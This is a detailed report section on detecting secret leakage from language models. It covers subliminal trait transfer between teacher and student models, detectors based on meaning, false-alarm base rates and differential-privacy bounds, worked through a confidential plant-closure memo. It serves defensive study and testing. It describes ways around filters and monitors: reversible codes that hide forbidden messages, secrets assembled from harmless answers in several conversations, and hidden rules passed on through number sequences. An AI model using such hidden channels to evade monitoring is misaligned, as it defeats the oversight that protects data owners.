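Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found it was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. But they used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every add-on. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly.

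Full training could also transfer the trait, given enough data. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the trait passed strongly to both. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples. A dataset that appears safe when tested with one training method may therefore be unsafe with another.

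Exact matching can also miss a preference that a student model picked up from its teacher. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model itself, when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions. In a study by Nief and colleagues, students that were supposed to like wolves often said "wolverine".

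When a preference transfers between different models, the cause may be semantic leakage that a filter missed. In one variant, the teacher answers everyday questions instead of continuing number sequences, and a filter removes any answer that appears to express the teacher's preference. Students based on other models have still picked up the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the answers that passed the filter contained subtle traces of it, which people and LLM judges could often identify by reading. Feng and colleagues did find some transfer between different models through numbers, but it was weak.

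Rewriting the data may not remove the effect. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing. With memorized wording, by contrast, a paraphrase left a much weaker trace than an exact copy.

The main question for anyone protecting a secret is whether specific information can pass this way, and not just a preference such as a liking for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names or no name, so the arbitrary rule had partly carried over.

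They also trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have known beforehand. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple formula fitted directly to the network.

That student had access to the teacher's probabilities for each word, which most people who receive a model's output never see. When the researchers trained a student on the text alone, it learned to answer in the right format, with four numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation. The French rule did pass through plain text, but only after the researchers increased the training data from 90,000 number sequences to 4.5 million, and the best rate was still only 17.0%. In a separate test of letter counting, nothing passed to a student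 based on a different model. If a contractor trained a model on the Leeds manufacturer's synthetic emails, it might therefore pick up some of the habits of the model that wrote them, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to learn a date or a number of job losses in the same way.

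## How well do detectors based on meaning close the gap?

Detectors that compare meaning catch many leaks that an exact-match tripwire misses. The best of them, language models that look for a specific secret, match human readers' judgments in about nine cases out of ten. They do much worse when a reader has to infer the secret. Because real leaks are usually rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

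### Five kinds of detector

The simplest step beyond exact matching is to count shared words. An n-gram detector raises an alarm if the output and the secret share *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-L, a score from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

The main sentence of the Leeds memo, "The company will close its Leeds plant on 14 March, with the loss of 412 jobs", has 16 words. A harmless line from the company's history, "The company opened its Leeds plant on 14 March 1988, with the creation of 300 jobs", has 12 of those words in the same order, so it scores 75%. The paraphrase "About four hundred people in Leeds will be out of work by spring, when the factory stops production" has only two, so it scores 12.5%. A detector with a threshold of 50% would flag the harmless line and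 miss the leak.

Another approach is to turn each text into an embedding and measure the angle between the two lists of numbers. For embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …)).

If *a* is (3, 4) and *b* is (4, 3), their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and the detector flags any score above a chosen threshold. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two.

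Faithful paraphrases score high. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), reworded medical questions and answers averaged 0.93 to 0.95 in similarity to the originals. But a filter also needs harmless text to score low, and harmless text on the same topic often doesn't. Changing one digit may barely affect the score.

An entailment model classifies whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In principle this handles numbers better, because "912 jobs" contradicts "412 jobs" even if the sentences are otherwise identical. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (2025) measures leakage by checking whether each statement implies the other, scoring each check 1 for yes or 0 for no, and averaging the two scores.

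For catching leaks, though, the two directions aren't equally useful. The memo implies "The company has a plant in Leeds", which everyone knows, and "The Leeds plant will close", which is the secret. Neither sentence implies the whole memo, so both score 0.5. A better detector would split the memo into separate facts and check whether the output implies any of the confidential ones. It would still miss hints, because advice about a lease doesn't strictly imply anything about a closure.

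An LLM judge can recognize hints, and a tester can tell it in plain words what counts as a leak, but its verdicts depend heavily on those instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) also notes that LLM judges in general are prone to "beauty bias" and struggle with specialist language.

A reader test doesn't compare the output with the secret at all. The tester shows the output to a person or a model that doesn't know the secret, then asks a question such as "Which plant will close?" The output leaks if it helps the reader answer correctly. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put a number on this by comparing the probability that the reader gives the correct answer before and after seeing the output:

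leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before)).

Suppose a reader thought Leeds had a 10% chance of closing and now thinks it has a 90% chance. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.009 × ln 9 ≈ 0.02, because the reader still considers the closure very unlikely.

A reader test can catch leaks that comparing texts would miss. However, its result depends on what the reader already knows, and the tester has to think of the right question.

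The table shows how the five detectors would probably handle versions of the memo. The word-overlap column comes from counting words, with a threshold of 50%, and the other columns show expected behavior that has not been measured. In the last row, the closure is already public and only the number of jobs is still secret.

| Output | A leak? | Word overlap | Embeddings | Entailment | LLM judge | Reader test |
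|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's main sentence | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| "About four hundred people in Leeds will be out of work by spring, when the factory stops production." | Yes | Silent | Probably alarm | Probably alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| "I would hold off on signing a lease near the Leeds plant." | Yes, a hint | Silent | Uncertain | Silent | Uncertain | Some rise in suspicion |
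| "The company will employ 2,218 people in Yorkshire at the end of March." | To some readers | Silent | Uncertain | Silent | Probably silent | Alarm if the reader knows February's figure |
| "The company opened its Leeds plant on 14 March 1988, with the creation of 300 jobs." | No | Alarm | Probably alarm | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The memo's main sentence with "912 jobs" | No | Alarm | Probably alarm | Silent | Silent | Silent |

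### Rephrased exam questions

Research on benchmarks provided an early comparison of these methods. Developers usually check their training data for test questions by searching for shared runs of words or characters. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* how easily paraphrasing defeats this search. They trained Llama 2 13B on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about as high as GPT-4's at the time, and a search for shared phrases found no contamination.

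They then tested detectors on 100 pairs containing a question and its rewording, and 100 random pairs of questions. The table shows the range of F1 scores across three subjects. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of rewordings the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flagged every pair would score 0.67.

| Detector | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
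|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, ordinary model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Embedding search, then an LLM judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The embedding results were erratic. On US history, the multilingual model scored 0.985 for questions translated into Chinese and 0.111 for questions reworded in English. Yang and colleagues also found that no single threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while one of 0.4 would produce many false alarms in algebra.

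The method in the bottom row uses embeddings only to find the training examples most similar to each test question. A strong model such as GPT-4 then checks whether any of them is a rewording of the question. In CodeAlpaca, a public set of training examples written by an OpenAI model, the method found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in a coding benchmark.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would catch leaks. Random pairs of questions are easier to tell apart than a confidential memo and a harmless text about the same plant. And half the pairs were real matches, whereas very few of an assistant's answers will be leaks.

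Yang and colleagues also found pairs of math problems with the same structure but different names and numbers, and left open whether these count as contamination. With a secret, whether anything has leaked can depend on whether the numbers are the same.

### Filters and data-loss prevention

There is little evidence on how well embedding filters catch private information, but a related task shows how they can fail. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a filter that scores text by meaning to detect malicious instructions to AI agents. Compared with another configuration of the same defense, it raised the detection rate for one large class of attacks from 53% to 93%. It also flagged 143 harmless texts that the other configuration had passed. In a random sample of eight of these, four were ordinary requests, including one about repairing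 a cracked pipe. The scores of the 143 texts overlapped so much with those of real attacks that changing the threshold to remove the false alarms would have lost a similar number of detections.

Data-loss-prevention tools scan text for sensitive material before it reaches somewhere it shouldn't. Older ones look for known values and formats, such as card numbers. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instead has a language model read everything a user is about to send to a coding agent and decide whether to block it. In its final evaluation, it missed 13 sensitive texts, four of which were confidential business data that nobody had marked as confidential. It also blocked 17 harmless texts, five of which were clearly labeled test data with realistic values.

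Some of these errors probably came from the model's instructions, which were to block text with restriction markers and to block example credentials that followed a real format. A tool with similar instructions might block the Leeds memo because it has "CONFIDENTIAL" at the top but let through a summary that leaves the word out.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a more limited monitor for the calls that AI agents make to other software. It recognizes exact values, canaries and "registered derivations", which are altered forms of a secret that the owner lists in advance. In a small check, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and allowed all three authorized ones. For the memo, the owner could register "about four hundred jobs" and "mid-March". The monitor can't recognize a paraphrase the owner hasn't registered, but it should raise fewer false alarms than a general search for similar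 meaning.

The owner can also mark a document so that a detector of meaning can recognize text derived from it. *SemTrace* (2026) gives each protected document a code and spreads the code's bits over points of meaning, so the code doesn't depend on a fixed string. In tests on reviews of papers from two machine learning conferences, it identified 98% to 100% of the reviews that came from protected papers and flagged none of the matched controls. It still identified 94% to 98% after one kind of paraphrase attack, but another kind weakened detection more.

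These preliminary results suggest that a meaningful sentinel can survive rewording. But the owner can learn from it only that a model has used the document, as with a random reference number. If the assistant reveals one fact from the memo in a single sentence, very little of the code is likely to survive.

### LLM judges against human readers

Researchers who use LLM judges to measure privacy leaks often check a sample of the verdicts by hand. The judge in *PrivacyBench* (2025) agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations. For *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants in group conversations, agreement was 94% to 96% over 103 samples. The judge in *AgentCIScope* (2026) agreed with human labels on whether an agent had leaked anything in 46 of 50 tasks, and on whether it had leaked a particular protected attribute for 95.5% of 157 attributes.

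Agreement, like accuracy, can look high just because one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 to 0.92 for the judge in *MuPPET* and 0.83 to 0.89 for the one in *AgentCIScope*, so these judges could recognize leaks. *AgentCIScope* credits its judge's performance to clear rules about what was private and to the requirement that the judge point to the leaked content.

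The definition of a leak also matters. *PrivacyBench* counted a secret as leaked only if the output revealed its core details completely and explicitly. Under that rule, the paraphrase about four hundred people in Leeds might not count. The judge sometimes flagged partial disclosures that the human reviewer, following the rule, did not count as leaks. These flags were errors by the study's standard, but a company trying to keep the closure secret would want to see them.

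*CI-Work* (2026) used a broader definition. It gave AI agents office tasks, such as writing a message to a colleague, along with a mixture of necessary and sensitive information. Three people and an LLM judge decided whether each agent had used each sensitive item. The judge matched the people's majority verdict 88.0% of the time, and any two of the people agreed 84% to 86% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one more person, but 38 of its 43 mistakes were missed leaks.

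The paper says that the judge may miss a small number of subtle cases, about 10%. That appears to be a share of all items (38 of roughly 360), so the share of leaks it missed must be higher. It would be about 21% if half of the items were leaks, and about 42% if a quarter were. The researchers rightly treat the leak rates in their main experiments as lower bounds.

### When the leak is an inference

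*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. The researchers gave 11 models profiles of invented people, a task, and a limit on how precisely the answer could describe one attribute. For example, if a person comes from San Francisco and the answer can be no more specific than the country, "the United States" is acceptable, but "California" is a violation even though it doesn't name the city.

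Their detector resembles a reader test. A language model is given only the output and the type of attribute, such as location or occupation, and reports the most specific value it can. A program then finds that value in a tree of places, ages, ethnicities or jobs and checks whether it is more specific than the limit allows. The researchers ran everything twice, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once with Claude Sonnet 5.

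The models broke the limit in 10.0% of cases according to GPT-4o and 13.7% according to Sonnet. A search for the exact private value or its known aliases missed 81.5% of the violations GPT-4o found and 84.7% of those Sonnet found. A looser rule, which required more than half of the value's words in order, missed 54.0% and 59.8%, respectively.

Some of these misses are unavoidable, since a search for "San Francisco" can't find "California". GPT-4o classified 62% of violations as this kind, where the output gave more detail than allowed but less than the full value. But exact search also missed at least half of the other 38%, where the output gave away the full value, since it caught only 18.5% of all violations. In one example, the forbidden fact was that someone was a special education teacher. The model didn't name the job, but it wrote that the person designed "individualized education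 programs".

These miss rates depend on the judges being right. To check this, Fujita and colleagues compared several detectors with human labels on 289 outputs. The scores are F1, given here out of 100.

| Detector | With GPT-4o | With Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 29.4 (no model) | 29.4 (no model) |
| ROUGE-L | 30.2 (no model) | 30.2 (no model) |
| Language model with a simple request | 25.6 | 31.4 |
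| Language model with detailed rules and the tree | 57.1 | 61.5 |

A language model given a simple request did no better than counting words. The detailed rules and the tree roughly doubled the score to around 60, which is still far from reliable. The researchers didn't test how much the rules and the tree each contributed.

The same data show that raw agreement can be misleading. The judge and the human labels agreed on whether there was a violation in 93% of the 289 outputs, all but about 21. But if the F1 scores come from the same counts, both found a violation in only about 14 to 17 outputs, and a program that never raised an alarm would have agreed with the human labels between 87% and 95% of the time.

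The human labels may be part of the problem. On ten outputs that all eight annotators read, pairs of annotators agreed on what a reader could infer only 56.6% of the time. Each judge matched the reference answer on seven of the ten, and the annotators matched it 65.4% of the time. No detector can agree closely with every annotator when people disagree this much about what a text reveals.

The measured violation rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an inference. Fujita and colleagues found a rate of 1.9% when they counted only facts that the output stated or strictly implied. The rate rose to 10.0% when they also counted reasonable inferences, and to 19.9% when they added stereotypes, such as guessing someone's ethnicity from a name. Customers can learn very little from a company's reported leak rate unless the company also explains what it counted as a leak.

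Examples can make judges more consistent. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four recent models agreed with each other more often after seeing how people had labeled other answers to the same task. People still need to read outputs by hand, as Huang and colleagues did with 200 agent outputs, to find out whether the judges are right.

Judges are weakest when a secret shapes an answer that never mentions it. Fairoze and colleagues tested a judge on such answers, and its advantage was only 0.058.

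### Eleven false alarms for every real one

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant writes a million answers, of which 1,000 leak the closure. A detector finds 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, so its advantage is 0.89, higher than that of most of the detectors described so far.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
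| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8%, are real. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 363 hours, or about nine working weeks.

In general, if a share π of the outputs are leaks, the share of alarms that are real is

(TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

On a test set where half of the outputs are leaks, the same detector would look excellent, with about 99% of its alarms real.

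For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a detector is this good would take about 3,300 harmless answers without a single false alarm. The comparisons with human labels described above used a few hundred cases at most. In *CI-Work*, the judge wrongly flagged five of at most 360 harmless items, a rate of at least 1.4%, so the 1% assumed in this example is not pessimistic.

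Having a second detector review every alarm can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it confirms 810 real leaks and about 100 false alarms, so 89% of the confirmed alarms are real, although the overall true-positive rate falls to 81%. But the mistakes are probably related, because an article about the plant's history could trigger both detectors. If the second detector wrongly confirms 30% of the false alarms, only about 21% of the confirmed alarms are real.

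False alarms also distort estimates of how often a system leaks. The raw alarm rate here is 1.09%, about eleven times the true leak rate of 0.1%. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

leak rate = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The denominator is the detector's advantage. The formula recovers the 1,000 leaks exactly, but only if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate is 1%, a tester who believed it was 1.05% would estimate about 440 leaks, and one who believed it was 0.95% would estimate about 1,560.

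An exact-match tripwire would find fewer of these leaks but raise almost no false alarms, which is a good reason to keep it after installing a detector that catches more.

### Can a filter on meaning be complete?

Better models should reduce these error rates, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) offers three arguments that no filter on meaning can ever catch everything.

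Their opening argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about programs. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. Models write programs, so no filter can reliably recognize every program with a forbidden behavior.

A filter that checks only a model's output can't rule out hidden messages if the model can follow instructions to write its answer in a reversible code and the recipient may know how to decode it. For any harmless sentence and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden sentence into the harmless one. A filter that must block every text that could carry a forbidden message to someone therefore has to block all text.

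Harmless answers can also add up to a secret. Suppose an outsider learns in one conversation that the manufacturer has three plants in Yorkshire, at Leeds, York and Hull. In another, the assistant says York and Hull have work until next year. In a third, it says the company will have two Yorkshire sites from April. A filter that checks each answer separately may find nothing wrong, but together the answers reveal that Leeds is closing.

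All three arguments concern guarantees, and none can be used to estimate how often a filter will fail. Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, though checking what programs do is hard in practice too. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still worth having. The argument about codes applies only if the recipient knows the code, the model can apply it accurately and the filter can't see the request. An assistant that summarizes the memo for a curious customer isn't using a secret code, so this argument gives no reason to think a judge would miss the summary.

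The argument about combined answers is more relevant to ordinary use, because nobody has to deceive the model. But it is also limited, because the person asking must know how the pieces fit together, and sometimes that requires already knowing the secret. For example, someone could get a model to spell out the memo one letter at a time, but only if they already knew which letters to ask for.

The 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues tests this argument with experiments. One model tried to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry with the help of a larger model, and a safety filter checked every request to the larger model and every answer from it. Each attempt involved about six exchanges, and on average the filter flagged at most 0.34 of them. Yet the answers raised the first model's confidence in the correct choices, with an average leakage of 0.38 to 0.95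 on the scale described earlier. Judging the answers one at a time would have greatly understated what they revealed together.

The paper also proves a limit on what a filter can guarantee. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, *k* answers can leak up to *k*ε, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. With a limit of 0.02 per answer, a hundred answers could leak 2 in total, enough to raise a reader's confidence from 10% to 90% that Leeds will close.

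A filter can enforce such a limit by returning each answer only some of the time and otherwise returning nothing. If the worst possible answer would leak 2 and the limit is 0.02, the filter can answer only 1% of the time, which also makes it 99% less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that protecting against this kind of inference always reduces usefulness.

How much this matters depends on the secret. Knowledge of chemistry is useful to many honest people, so limiting it hinders many of them. But few customers need to know about the future of the Leeds plant, so the company could restrict answers about its sites and staffing without restricting answers about prices or deliveries. This would mainly affect people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as a supplier planning next year's orders.

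An imperfect filter is therefore more useful against accidents than against a determined attacker. If it catches 90% of leaks, it reduces 1,000 accidental leaks to 100. But if its misses are independent, an attacker who makes *n* attempts has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of getting at least one leak through, which is more than half after seven attempts and about 90% after 22. Counting each user's alarms across conversations would help, because an attacker would probably set off several before succeeding.

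For secrets that would do serious harm if leaked, Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as controlling which users and programs can reach the data. The manufacturer could withhold the memo from any assistant that talks to outsiders. The assistant then couldn't paraphrase the memo, though it might still infer the closure from other documents.

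## What would a sound test for transformed leakage look like?

A sound test changes the secret at random, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether an observer can tell from the outputs which secret the model had. If so, the outputs leaked something, whether by copying, paraphrase or inference.

### Swapping the secret

Suppose the Leeds manufacturer's security staff want to know whether their assistant gives away the closure when outsiders ask ordinary questions. They could run this test:

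1. Write two memos that are identical except that one closes the plant in Leeds and the other closes the plant in York.
2. Toss a coin to decide which memo goes into the assistant's prompt.
3. Start a new conversation and ask a fixed set of questions, with the same model, settings and other documents every time.
4. Give the answers to an observer, who can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier. The observer can read both memos but doesn't know how the coin landed.
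5. Ask the observer which memo was in the prompt, and how sure they are.
6. Repeat with a new toss each time and count the correct guesses.

An observer who learns nothing from the answers will be right about half the time. The staff score the guess the same way whether the assistant printed the memo, paraphrased it, advised against a lease in Leeds or conspicuously avoided the city. They don't have to define a leak in advance or decide how similar two texts must be.

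Random assignment also answers the objection that a correct inference may be only a good guess. An observer who knows that the Leeds plant has lost money for years may confidently say "Leeds" every time, but will be right in only half of the trials because the coin toss doesn't depend on the plant's finances.

Fairoze and colleagues describe their experiments as a game of this kind, in which an observer chooses some prompts, reads the answers and guesses a fact about the hidden context. The canary test of Choi and colleagues is similar, but it compares a prompt that contains the canary with one that doesn't. An observer can sometimes tell these prompts apart for reasons unrelated to what the canary says, such as a longer prompt changing the length of the answers. Choi and colleagues reduce this risk by replacing another example with the canary instead of adding it. Swapping Leeds for York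 reduces the risk further, because both prompts contain a closure and only the place differs.

The test measures only leakage from what the staff swap. If the prompt also includes emails canceling deliveries to the Leeds canteen, they will point to Leeds in every trial, so the observer's score won't reflect what the emails reveal. To measure that, the staff would need two full sets of documents, one consistent with each closure.

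Testing secrets in training data is harder because each new coin toss would require training another model. So testers usually plant many secrets in one training run and toss a coin for each, as Mitchell and colleagues did in effect with their planted and held-back canaries. The manufacturer could adapt this method to test for facts instead of wording. It could invent 1,000 small sites, randomly assign each a closing month of March or September, and train a model on emails that never describe a closure in the same words twice. If an observer could then tell which month went with which site, the facts would have leaked despite the rewording.

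### From guesses to bits

A fair coin toss contains one bit of information. If an observer guesses the toss correctly with probability *p*, the outputs reveal at least

1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

H(*p*) measures the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. At 50% accuracy, H(*p*) is 1, so the minimum leak is zero. At 100%, it is 0, and the outputs reveal the whole bit. The same is true at 0%, because reversing every guess gives the right answer.

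In the story tests by Holtzman and West, the reader was right 79.3% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick under the milder secrecy instruction and 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4 under the stricter one. The formula gives about 0.26 bits for the first score and 0.57 bits for the second, so the reader had more information in the case where nearly every guess was wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes independent trials and the comparisons reused the same 15 stories. The reader also saw two stories at a time, so the bits are per pair of stories, not per story.

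With more than two possible secrets, a tester can estimate leakage from the probabilities that the observer assigns to them. A random two-digit number contains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Fairoze and colleagues calculated the remaining uncertainty by averaging −log₂ of the probability that a decoder gave to each correct digit, then adding the averages for the two digits. The lowest totals were 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the answers revealed at least 4.58 and 6.10 bits.

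Even these figures are probably too low. The best decoders identified every test secret for both models, which implies that nearly all 6.64 bits leaked. The figures presumably fell short because the decoders assigned too little probability to their correct answers.

### What a score of 50% leaves open

A score reliably above or below 50% shows that the outputs leak. A score of 50% shows only that this observer found no leak with these secrets and questions, and a stronger observer might find one. In one defense that Choi and colleagues tested, GPT-5 read each answer and replaced it with "None" if it detected a leak. Their canary test still revealed the canary's presence with every model they tried.

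The staff should first check that their observer can detect an obvious leak. Holtzman and West did this by giving models a word without telling them to keep it secret. The observer then matched stories to words 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. Holtzman and West also showed every pair of stories in both orders, because some models tended to choose a story by its position.

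If the observer is a trained classifier, the staff must score it on conversations it hasn't trained on, as Fairoze and colleagues did with a tenth of their sample. A team that tries many observers and questions needs a second such set, so that it can pick the best combination on one set and report that combination's score on the other. Otherwise, it could mistake a lucky result for a leak.

The number of trials needed depends on how small a leak the staff want to find. The table shows roughly how many independent trials give an 80% chance of detecting a leak at the 5% significance level.

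| Observer's true accuracy | Minimum leak per trial | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 20 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 190 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 780 |
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 19,600 |

Average accuracy can hide rare but complete leaks. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers name the plant and the rest reveal nothing. The observer will be right 50.5% of the time, and the staff would need about 78,000 trials to distinguish that from guessing. But if the observer also reports confidence, they will be sure of about ten guesses in 1,000, and all ten will be right. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,024. This is the best reason to record confidence in step 5.

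Small leaks can also add up. An observer whose guess from one answer is right 55% of the time would be right about 84% of the time by taking the majority of guesses from 101 answers, if the errors are independent. Each trial should therefore include as many answers as a persistent outsider could realistically collect.

The number of bits leaked doesn't measure harm. The staff could run the same test with 412 job losses in one memo and 417 in the other, and a perfect score would again mean one bit, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. Some answers also have to depend on the secret. If a supplier asks where to deliver parts in April, an assistant can't give the right address without revealing something about which plant will be open. The staff have to decide which facts matter and who may learn them, because a score can't determine either.

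### A bound from above

A controlled test can prove a minimum for how much a system leaks, and differential privacy can prove a maximum that holds even for observers nobody has thought of.

Suppose *D*₁ and *D*₂ are two collections of data that differ in one record, such as the Leeds memo in one and the York memo in the other. A system *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

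P(*M*(*D*₁) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*₂) is in *S*) + δ.

Now let *S* be all the outputs that would make an observer say "Leeds". The probability on the left is the observer's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR can be at most 2.7%. The table gives the limits for other values of ε, again with δ = 0.

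| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible accuracy in the coin-toss test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the proof rules out almost nothing.

Testers can also use the inequality to calculate a lower bound on ε from test results. With δ = 0, Choi and colleagues' formula requires ε to be at least ln(TPR / FPR) and at least ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)). In the earlier example with invented codenames, the test had a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1%, so the assistant's ε would have to be at least ln 30 ≈ 3.4, before allowing for sampling error.

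Panda and colleagues audited a language model whose training guaranteed an ε of at most 4, and used canaries to show that ε was at least about 1. If the audit had given a lower bound reliably above 4, it would have exposed a mistake in the proof or the code.

### What the guarantee costs

Developers usually get this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the model at each training step, then adding random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a model with a billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start. Its developers point out that private fine-tuning alone leaves the original training data at risk, but acknowledge that private models are still less useful than ordinary ones.

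Private fine-tuning can make small models much less useful. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 3. On four measures of usefulness, each scored from 0 to 1, private fine-tuning lowered Gemma-2-2B's scores by 0.04 to 0.13 and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B's by 0.15 to 0.50. Raising ε from 3 to 8 recovered little of Gemma's lost usefulness.

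Choi and colleagues tested a method for protecting private examples in a prompt. It divides the examples into groups, gets one answer from the model for each group, adds noise to the vote counts and returns the answer with the highest count. Even without noise, the method was less accurate than an ordinary prompt, partly because splitting up the examples itself reduces accuracy.

Their method for longer answers averages the embeddings of several private answers and adds noise. It then returns the answer closest to this noisy average from a set the model wrote without seeing the private examples. The returned answer can't copy or paraphrase a private example, but the canary test still detected leakage at higher values of ε because the choice of answer depended on the examples. The answers were also much less useful than ordinary ones.

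Adding noise for privacy can also make retrieval less useful. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the scores a system uses to find relevant documents. In one setup, a model answered 55.5% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval but only 39.4% with ε = 1, below the study's baseline of 46.4%. Accuracy returned to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless.

*DP-Fusion* (2025) takes a more targeted approach by limiting how much the sensitive words in a prompt can influence a model's output. It reports a better balance between privacy and usefulness than earlier methods. But someone has to label the sensitive words, and the manufacturer might label the memo and forget the emails about the canteen.

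The more general difficulty is choosing the unit to protect. Mitchell and colleagues define it as one training example, and Choi and colleagues as one example in a prompt. Neither unit covers a secret like the closure of the Leeds plant, which dozens of emails might discuss. The guarantee weakens with each additional email, as it does for a Urania user who has many conversations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting several copies of a canary to test how well a system protects secrets that a small group shares.

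A guarantee for one answer weakens over a long conversation. *DP-MIND* (2026) cites recent work on this problem, but says existing methods don't systematically address prompts of a million tokens or more.

Nor does differential privacy hide general patterns, such as falling orders and staff numbers at Leeds, because they don't depend on any one record.

### What regulators ask for

The European Data Protection Board brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the EU's main privacy law. The chance of extracting anyone's personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be "insignificant", but the opinion doesn't give a numerical threshold.

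The opinion tells regulators to consider how thoroughly a developer has tested the model, and lists possible tests for regurgitation (verbatim or not), membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of training data. A search for exact copies would cover only part of that list. The opinion warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks", a limit that also applies to a score of 50%. Developers should document who ran the tests, when, how and with what results.

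The opinion is about personal data in training sets, so it wouldn't protect the closure itself, but it could apply to a model trained on a list of the 412 employees. It also sets no test for secrets in a prompt.

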